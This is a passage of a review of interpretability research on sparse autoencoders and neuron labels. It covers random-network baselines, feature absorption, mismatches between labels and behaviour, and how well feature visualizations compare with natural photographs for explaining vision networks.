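The noise control supports this explanation, since label scores fell to chance once a token no longer had a consistent embedding. But random networks may also add some sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed patternless noise through a small random network with a nonlinear step, the output was easier to rebuild from a few active features than the noise was. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

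On this account, the coherent examples from a random network accurately show when a feature fires. The "Stark" feature does fire on "Stark", and a label describing it that way could have high specificity and sensitivity. But it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned to detect the word, because the word was already distinct in the input and the SAE learned a feature for it.

This mistake is especially easy to make with language, because single words already have meanings. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once) doesn't correspond to one rare symbol in the input, so the input may contain less ready-made meaning for a random network to pass on.

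### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained model and make the SAE partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), mainly with Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features. The "frozen encoder" baseline fixes the weights that determine when each feature fires, *w*ᵢ, at random values, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the directions *d*ᵢ. The "frozen decoder" fixes every *d*ᵢ at random values instead. The "soft-frozen decoder" lets each *d*ᵢ move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

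The label scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a label for each of 200 features from up to 15 of the feature's top-activating texts. It then used the label to sort 100 texts, half of which activated the feature at various strengths. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

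The last figure is more relevant here because a feature's examples depend on when it fires, and only the frozen encoder makes this random. Its features are the closest equivalent to the random directions in BERT, and most of them scored poorly. The scoring was also stricter than in the BERT study because the labels had to account for weaker activations too, whereas the BERT annotators saw only the top ten sentences.

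The soft-frozen SAE is less constrained than its name suggests, because it can freely learn when each feature fires. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can move partway towards a feature without reaching it. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that start. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so a direction can become much more similar to a feature while staying within the permitted distance.

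The team also compared the SAEs on three other measures. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as whether a review is favourable. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

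| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These figures are for one common type of SAE at one layer. Across two types of SAE, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good.

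In a smaller test on images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, with entirely random ones. They looked at images from four levels of each feature's activation, not only the highest. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference between trained and random features wasn't always clear.

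They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure separately. This recommendation seems right, but they also say the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is much truer of the soft-frozen decoder than of the other two.

### Measures that separate trained from random

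Reconstruction separated the SAEs most reliably, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that the individual features are correct. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features that each type recovered were mostly the common ones.

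The editing scores, which come from interventions, separated the SAEs less well. In the table, the fully trained SAE scored clearly higher than the frozen-encoder and frozen-decoder SAEs, but about the same as the soft-frozen SAE.

Heap and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the examples. For each feature, they calculate how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

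Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token *t*. With base-2 logarithms, *H* is 0 if all the activation falls on "Stark" and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight tokens. In the trained models, *H* rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, because most features fired on only one or a few tokens.

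A high *H* is not enough by itself. The noise control also had one, because its features fired on many unrelated tokens. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. The team calls this analysis preliminary, and it would undervalue a trained model's real single-word features. But it gives researchers a simple way to check a coherent list, by looking for something the examples share besides a repeated word.

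## What the strongest examples leave out: weak firing and silence

A unit can do better than every random baseline and still have a misleading list of examples. In the invented chess case, the top 20 sentences didn't show that the unit also fired weakly on other subjects and didn't fire on some chess sentences. Researchers have found both kinds of omission in real networks.

### A bias that appeared in the middle range

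In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) deliberately built a bias into a network to see what weaker activations can reveal. They trained a small classifier to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart in images of a white shape on a black background. In part of the training data, squares always appeared on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position indicated the shape in about 60% of images. The network learned some of this shortcut. Its internal activations were somewhat alike for shapes in similar positions, which did not happen when the training data had no bias.

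The team then looked at the network's output for "square", which is high when the network is confident that it sees one. The six images with the highest outputs were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The team also picked six random images with outputs near zero, where the network is undecided. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. A large square apparently produces a high output wherever it is, so position makes a visible difference only when the evidence from the shape is weaker. Twelve images are weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared in a network with a much stronger bias.

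O'Mahony and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on real photographs, but they did use mid-range photographs to reduce a bias. One of their classifiers sorted celebrity photos from the CelebA dataset into blonde and not blonde. Blonde men make up about 1% of the training photos, and the classifier had learned to associate blonde hair with women. For each of the two outputs, the team took the 2,000 photos with values nearest zero. Because some photos were in both groups, this gave 3,839 photos, about 2% of the training set, which contained 55% of the classifier's errors on that set. The team discarded photos with doubtful labels and sorted the rest into three clusters, one of which consisted of blonde people with features associated with men, such as short hair.

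They used this cluster to retrain the network's last layer. The lowest accuracy for any combination of hair colour and gender rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. They did the same with Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background rose from 68.4% to 87.8%, while average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

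These gains show that mid-range photos contain useful information about a bias, but not that the top photos would have failed to reveal it. Still, the top photos could easily have been ambiguous. About 94% of the blonde people in the CelebA training photos are women, so ten of them picked at random would all be women 56% of the time. A top ten of only blonde women would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier relied on gender.

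The method also requires a known midpoint. For a classifier's output, this is zero, where the network is undecided. A hidden neuron or an SAE feature has no such point, and the team left hidden layers for later work.

### How a pattern fades as activation falls

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how much harder an SAE feature's pattern is to see when the feature fires weakly. They used SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest. Each test question had four text snippets on which the feature fired, all from the same strength group, and one on which it did not. The task was to find the odd one out, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The test didn't require anyone to write a label, so a badly worded label could not lower the score.

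The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest groups. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest.

Features varied widely around this average. The highest-scoring features stayed above 75% accuracy even in the weakest groups, while accuracy for the others fell more steeply. So for some features, weak firings fit the same pattern as strong ones and are not just noise. A researcher who has seen only the top examples can't tell which kind of feature they are looking at.

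In a second version of the test, the feature fired on all five snippets, but one came from a different strength group. If a feature represented a single thing that is either present or absent, its strong and weak examples would look alike, and accuracy would be about 20%. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a weak snippet among four strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strong snippet among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Strong examples may resemble each other closely, so a weak one stands out. Weak examples may be so varied that a strong one looks more typical than the rest.

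A feature sometimes fires weakly on inputs that have no meaningful connection to its apparent concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature that did this on a group of inputs that had a separate feature of their own.

### Writing new text to test a feature

To find silence, researchers need texts that ought to make a unit fire. Tian and colleagues had a language model write them.

They gave GPT-4.1-mini the fifteen snippets they had collected for a feature, marked the tokens that made it fire, and asked for new snippets that kept whatever the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. For each feature, they ran ten of the new snippets through the original model. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of those snippets on which it fired. They didn't show GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, because in early trials adding a machine-written one made the new snippets less likely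 to make the feature fire. The team thinks this happened because some labels were too general.

Their most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 passed two filters, and most of these had high sensitivity. But sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with interpretability, as measured by label scores. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) at 0.2 or less.

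Eight of these highly interpretable features did not fire on any of their new texts. For three of the eight, the test may have been flawed, because the new snippets began with the words that were supposed to make the feature fire, so there was no earlier context.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, the team showed annotators several real examples for a feature and one further text, without revealing its source. In 62 cases this was a generated text that had failed to make the feature fire, in 24 another real example, and in 16 a text written for a different feature. The annotators called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated only one failed text "unrelated", but judged all 16 texts written for other features to be unrelated or weakly related.

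The 83% is uncertain because there were so few real examples (Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 64% to 93%), but the failed texts clearly weren't bad imitations in general. The annotators may have overlooked a subtle difference that mattered to the feature. If so, someone labelling the feature from the same examples would probably overlook it too, and the label would still be too broad.

Sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. Across 29 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after the team adjusted for how often features fire. It also appeared in all seven types of SAE in a second collection.

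These averages depend heavily on the filters. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, which excluded rare features. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its own examples after the team cut them down to short snippets. Without this second requirement, a feature that needs a long passage to fire would look insensitive because the snippets were too short. Among the features that fired often enough, the second requirement removed 51% in the narrowest of the 29 SAEs and 79% in the widest.

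In the second collection, applying the requirement raised the average sensitivity of the 112 SAEs from 0.83 to 0.98, which implies an average of about 0.55 for the removed features. Some of those features were probably fine and just needed more context. Still, the 6% figure covers only features that had already fired reliably on short texts, so the rate among all readable features is probably higher.

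### Why "math" can fall silent on algebra

One cause of silence lies in how SAEs are trained. Suppose a model represents mathematics with a direction *m* and algebra with a direction *a*, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, so on such a text the model's activations are *m* + *a*. An SAE can reconstruct this sum perfectly in two ways:

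| | Firing on algebra | Directions used | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "math" and "algebra" | *m* and *a* | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Merged feature | "algebra" only | (*m* + *a*)/√2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Training penalises the sum of the activations, so it favours the second solution. The SAE still uses its "math" feature for geometry and any other mathematics without a feature of its own, so the "math" feature fires on mathematics except algebra. Its top examples would all be about mathematics, and nothing in them would suggest that algebra is an exception.

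In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption because the specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one. They first produced it with artificial data containing four known features. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered them all perfectly. They then made one feature occur only with another, as algebra does with mathematics, and the SAE's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

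"A is for Absorption" looks for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to represent words that start with S. It did not fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word, and a feature for the word "short" fired instead.

The researchers used an intervention to check that the "short" feature had taken over representing "starts with S" from the main feature. They had already trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a word's first letter from the model's activations, which gave them a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's direction overlapped with it only slightly, about a fifth as much as the main feature's did. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly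 reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity scores in SAEs that had more features or kept fewer of them active. Wider SAEs plausibly have more absorption because they have room for more specific features. However, the direct evidence concerns spelling, and Tian and colleagues do not report how many of their silent features absorption explains.

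*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a related effect, in which some features active on a simple prompt stop firing when the prompt becomes more specific. These features tended to have slightly lower label scores than features that stayed active. Absorption could explain part of this.

### When features compete for places

A feature can also fall silent because of unrelated features. A TopK SAE, a common type, scores every feature on each input, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A feature with a positive score therefore won't fire if *k* others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call this "rank interference".

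*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often features stop firing when only the wording changes. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared texts with their paraphrases. Features that fire on at least half of all inputs nearly always fired on the paraphrase as well. Rarer features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, did so 65.0% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 features and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 features and a higher *k*.

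To separate the effects of width and *k*, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*. Averaged over the widths, the figure for rarer features fell from 64.5% at *k* = 32 to 49.7% at *k* = 128. Width made almost no difference. These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose when more features were active.

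The two studies started from different examples, which may explain the conflict. Tian and colleagues mostly used texts on which a feature fired strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues used any text on which it fired. A higher *k* lets in more features that barely pass the cutoff, and these are easily lost. In the group of firings closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. Width had no effect in these SAEs, but they were much smaller than those for Gemma, so it may have one at a larger scale.

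Some of these losses may be legitimate, since a feature that represents a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word. But that alone wouldn't explain why the losses are so concentrated near the cutoff.

Changing a single word can have a similar effect. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Across five combinations of model and SAE, only 66% to 73% of the most active features were the same afterwards. But the synonyms never switched off the five features that fired most strongly on the original text, so the turnover was among weaker ones. Words chosen to disrupt the features had a much larger effect.

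A feature is therefore most reliable on its strongest examples. Someone who reads only those will tend to overestimate how reliably it fires on other inputs.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

The sensitivity test compares a feature with its own examples, which may cover much less than its label. If every example for a "coffee" feature mentioned frappuccinos, the generated texts would mention them too, and the feature could get a perfect score even if it never fired on "espresso".

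Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature much like this. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with machine-written labels. One feature was labelled "words related to coffee", but of the coffee terms they tried, it fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica". Another, labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, did not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired mainly after "cup of" or "drank", and it also fired on "cup of poison".

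The feature in the study's title has the opposite problem. It is labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", so it fires on "coffin" as well as "coffee". People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so the examples in a list could easily all be about coffee. Another feature, labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, also fired on "morsel" and "morals".

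The researchers also steered these features. A steering coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and larger positive or negative values push the feature further up or down.

| Feature's label | Topic of the prompt | Without steering | With steering (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | Favourite drink | Margarita | Coffee (2) |
| References to coffee (the "coff" feature) | What people lowered at a funeral | Coffin | Casket (−20) |
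| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Camera settings | Exposure | The way a picture looks (−10) |
| Mentions of tennis and related terms | Favourite sport | Baseball | Soccer (1), tennis (2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | Favourite drink | Margarita | Coffee (5), tea and then coffee (6 and 8) |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example of a bird | Hummingbird | American robin (2, 5 and 10) |

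In the funeral test, the model still wrote about a burial, so steering seems to have suppressed the word "coffin" but left the idea intact. We would expect this if the feature represents a string of letters. In the camera test, the feature affected the word "exposure" in a context that had nothing to do with hazards. In both cases, a narrower label about the word would fit the feature's firing and its effects better than the original label.

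The tennis and pigeon results are harder to interpret. A weak push might move the model away from baseball without making tennis its most likely answer. The researchers also used a fixed random seed and short outputs, so a single surprising answer could be an accident. The robin is less likely to be an accident because it appeared at three strengths.

Other features matched their labels. The first coffee feature in the table fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and a feature for regret and sadness produced a sorrowful ending to a cheerful prompt about summer. Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand and say that the cases are not representative. Their study shows that mismatches between label and behaviour are easy to find, but it can't measure how common they are.

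Even features with nearly identical labels could behave differently. Five features in one layer all had labels about coffee. For each one, the researchers chose ten terms that suited its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups of terms. Someone who wanted to steer the model towards café culture would have had little reason to choose a feature by its label.

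### Sampling across the whole range

The simplest remedy is to read weak examples too, for instance by dividing a unit's firings into groups by strength, as Paulo and Belrose did, and reading a few from each. Even a small sample can expose a bad label. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled as discussions of climate change that fires on about 97% of all tokens. Twenty random firings would have been mostly about other things.

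Checking when a feature stays silent still requires separate tests, such as trying paraphrases and generated snippets. Absorption is a reason to include specific cases in these tests, so a test of a "math" feature should include algebra.

Wider sampling also makes the examples harder to read. If a list of twenty draws equally from ten strength groups, only two examples come from the strongest group, where the pattern is usually clearest. The drop from 78% to 65% in the odd-one-out test gives a rough idea of how much harder the examples become, but each set in that test came from a single group, so a list that mixes all ten could be more confusing. Readers may also see patterns that aren't there, as the BERT annotators sometimes did.

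In the CelebA study, interpreting the middle range took considerable work. The team removed 1,679 of the 3,839 photos because their labels conflicted with the output of an image-reading program. Of the three clusters that remained, one contained photos with odd lighting and other unusual images, another contained photos of hair between blonde and brown, and only the third revealed the bias.

Researchers can reduce this drawback by keeping the strength groups separate. They can form a label from the strongest examples, then check it against progressively weaker groups and note where it stops fitting. For the clearest features, the label may fit all but the weakest examples. For others, it will need a limit. The label for the invented chess unit, for example, would become "chess, when activation is above 6".

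## Inputs generated to excite a unit

The examples so far have been real texts and photographs, or close imitations of them, so the things a unit responds to appear only in combinations that occur in a dataset. In feature visualization, a program instead builds an image that makes the unit fire as strongly as possible. Researchers hoped the image would show what causes the firing, without the things that merely tend to appear alongside the cause. But in tests, people predicted a unit's behaviour no better from generated images than from photographs, and often worse.

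### From noise to a legible image

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this method in 2009. Starting from random noise, it produces meaningless speckled patterns unless researchers penalize unnatural images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that people barely notice but that change a network's output.

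With a penalty, the program looks for this image:

*x*\* = argmax [*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)]

Here *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation on image *x*, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that is larger for less natural images, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and "argmax" means the image that maximizes the whole expression.

The simplest penalties target fine detail, for example by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. They remove noise but also weaken real edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that the search strengthens only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes. The most realistic images come from restricting the search to plausible pictures with a second network trained on real photographs. But Olah and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from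 the second one.

Stronger constraints therefore tend to make an image easier to interpret but weaker as evidence about the unit. In the extreme case, the program can choose only among real photographs, so the method becomes a search for top-activating examples.

The constraints also have to suit the network. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 method fails on large modern networks, however many random transformations researchers add. The images they generated with it for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had far more fine detail than photographs do.

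Their solution treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad and smooth to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The program sets the magnitudes to their averages over real photographs and adjusts only the phases, which matter more for how people recognise objects. This method needs only two kinds of random change to produce recognisable images for large networks. It guarantees a natural amount of fine detail, but the arrangement of that detail could still be unlike anything in a photograph.

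### Separating causes from their companions

In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face. But if a unit responds only to the eyes, an image generated to excite it doesn't need to include the nose and ears. Olah and colleagues wrote that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

This reasoning works best without a penalty on unrealistic images, but the images are then hardest to make out. With the penalty, a feature may appear because it makes the picture more realistic, not because it excites the unit. For example, the program might add a face around the eyes because eyes alone look unnatural.

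A single generated image can also suggest too narrow a label. In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, the image for a unit in a middle layer contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once and penalised similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the unit most also helped to correct the first label, because they broadly supported this conclusion and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

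The researchers warn that pushing the generated images to differ from one another can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. They also generated images for random directions and found that these often looked interpretable, though less often than the images for neurons. An interpretable image is therefore weak evidence that a unit is special, much like a coherent list of top sentences in BERT.

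Some units respond to kinds of image that look quite different. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a network whose "grocery store" neuron has to recognise both rows of produce and the front of a shop. Earlier methods tended to mix such kinds in one picture, combining colours and parts that don't belong together. To separate them, the researchers sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, according to their activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimisation from this blurry average instead of noise. For the "bell pepper" neuron, this produced separate images of a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. They also applied the method to hidden neurons, starting from the 1,000 photographs that activated each neuron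 most, and found that neurons in higher layers responded to more kinds of image. These results are evidence against the idea that each unit has one ideal input. But the starting photographs determine which kinds the method can find, so it loses some of the independence from the dataset that made generated images attractive.

### Photographs work better in a prediction test

If an image explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to units in Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each unit was a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in an image. The unit's activation was the average over all positions.

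Participants saw two photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the strongly activating one. Guessing would succeed half the time. In the main version, they could consult nine reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation. The references were either images generated by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the network. They never included the two photographs in the question.

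| References | Correct with generated images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One high only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Generated images clearly helped, since participants in the first experiment did little better than chance without any references. But photographs helped more in every version. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. It is less certain how much more photographs helped, because accuracy with generated images was ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first, a bigger difference than expected from the reported margins of about four points each.

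The result doesn't seem to depend on expertise. Borowski and colleagues were surprised to find that people familiar with vision networks did no better than others. The result also doesn't depend much on which units the researchers chose. Sceptics had suspected that published visualizations looked clear because researchers had picked the clearest ones. Accuracy was slightly higher for units chosen for clear visualizations than for random units, but the difference was not significant, and photographs still led to higher accuracy than visualizations.

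One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the questions also used photographs, so a participant might match colours or backgrounds without understanding the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because researchers mostly want to know how a unit behaves on them. This reply is fair if the purpose is to predict the unit's response, but less convincing if it is to find what causes the unit to respond, because something that accompanies the cause can be just as useful for choosing between two ordinary photographs.

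### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim about causes more directly. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1, each partly covered by a plain square. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If they understood that a unit responded to a dog's head, for example, they should choose the copy where the head was visible.

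Five groups of 50 crowdworkers took the test with different reference images or none. They were right 67% of the time with nine generated images and 60% of the time with no references. Photographs, alone or mixed with generated images, gave about the same accuracy as generated images. The fifth group saw photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred, which should have made the cause easier to find, but they did no better. The two lead researchers scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers.

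Even the seven-point gain over having no references may overstate how much people learned about the units. Without any information about the unit, a person could be right about 63% of the time by always picking the copy with the main object visible, or by always picking the copy whose square covers the plainer area, such as blue sky.

The test could have missed some of the advantage of generated images. The square was always 90 pixels on each side, so it might cover both a dog's eyes and much of its face. Someone who knew that the unit responded only to eyes would then often give the same answer as someone who thought it responded to faces. Generated images were supposed to help people make this kind of distinction. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's size and shape limit the test's precision. Their results are good evidence against a large general advantage for generated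 images, but there could still be a smaller advantage for finer distinctions.

### Larger networks are no easier to read

There were reasons to expect better results from larger networks. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network with more units has less need to represent several things with each unit. Networks trained on more data also tend to classify inputs more as people do, which might mean they rely on features people recognise.

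Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with two photographs on nine vision networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network, they tested 84 randomly chosen units and collected answers from at least 63 crowdworkers. They recorded more than 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks.

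With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network. Larger networks and networks trained on more data did no better, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. All nine networks are small by current standards, and much larger ones might differ, but the study found no trend in that direction.

Generated images were again less helpful than photographs. The settings for generating them had mostly been tuned by hand for GoogLeNet, which might have put other networks at a disadvantage, so the researchers automatically adjusted the main settings for each network to make the images activate units to a comparable degree. One network benefited from generated images more than most: a version of ResNet-50, a common vision network, that had been trained to resist adversarial examples. This fits the idea that the fine patterns in generated images come from the same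 weakness as adversarial examples. But even for this network, photographs were far more helpful.

The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of those with the most extreme activations. The references stayed the same. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with generated images fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy with photographs fell further when the questions used the 95th percentile.

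This is a more serious problem than the gap between the two kinds of image. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than almost all others do, yet the references were already much less helpful for such photographs. High scores in the easier test therefore mostly reflect people's ability to predict extreme activations. People's scores for a unit in that test also poorly predicted how far their accuracy would fall in the harder one.

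Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder questions were unfair. If a unit's strongest activations formed a separate peak, the references might illustrate one kind of behaviour and the questions another. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the unit to behave similarly throughout. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two different kinds of photograph can produce activations that overlap enough to form one such peak.

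### How a network processes a generated image

Generated images help less, possibly because the network processes them differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by generating images for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, then passing those images through the whole network.

They chose the last layer because each of its units corresponds to a known class, such as cats. A good image for the "cat" unit should contain features typical of cats, such as paws, so it should activate the earlier layers somewhat as photographs of cats do. The team generated ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes and measured the similarity in each layer by rank correlation, which is 1 if the activations for two images rank in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

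They then put the results on a scale set by two comparisons between photographs:

*s* = (*r*ᵍ − *r*ᵈ) / (*r*ˢ − *r*ᵈ)

Here *r*ᵍ is the average correlation between a generated image and photographs of its class, *r*ˢ is the average between photographs of the same class, and *r*ᵈ is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose, for example, that cat photographs correlate at 0.30 with each other and at 0.20 with photographs of other things. If generated cat images correlate at 0.21 with cat photographs, *s* is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.

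*s* was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the network's responses to photographs of a class were no more similar to its response to the generated image for that class than to its responses to photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave much the same result.

The researchers note that some difference in how the earliest layers process generated and natural images would be harmless, because those layers respond to simple things such as edges and colours. They are concerned about differences in the middle layers, where units respond to textures and parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

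That conclusion seems somewhat too strong, partly because the comparison treats the same detector at two positions in an image as two separate activations. Photographs usually have their main object near the centre, whereas generated images often repeat fragments of an object all over. A generated image with cats' ears in every corner could activate the right detectors in the wrong places and get a low score. This could account for some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

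The researchers also checked whether the network processes any unfamiliar image differently. They repeated the comparisons between photographs with two other datasets, including NINCO, which contains only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. In most layers, the network still processed photographs of the same class much more similarly than it had processed generated images and photographs. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the original difference. But this check compared unfamiliar photographs with each other, while the original test compared generated images with photographs. The network might also process a drawing of a cat quite differently from a photograph of one, even if the drawing showed what the "cat" unit responds to.

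Passing the check wouldn't prove that an image is a good explanation. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A generated image of realistic cows on grass would pass the check but hide that the unit doesn't respond to cows. Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

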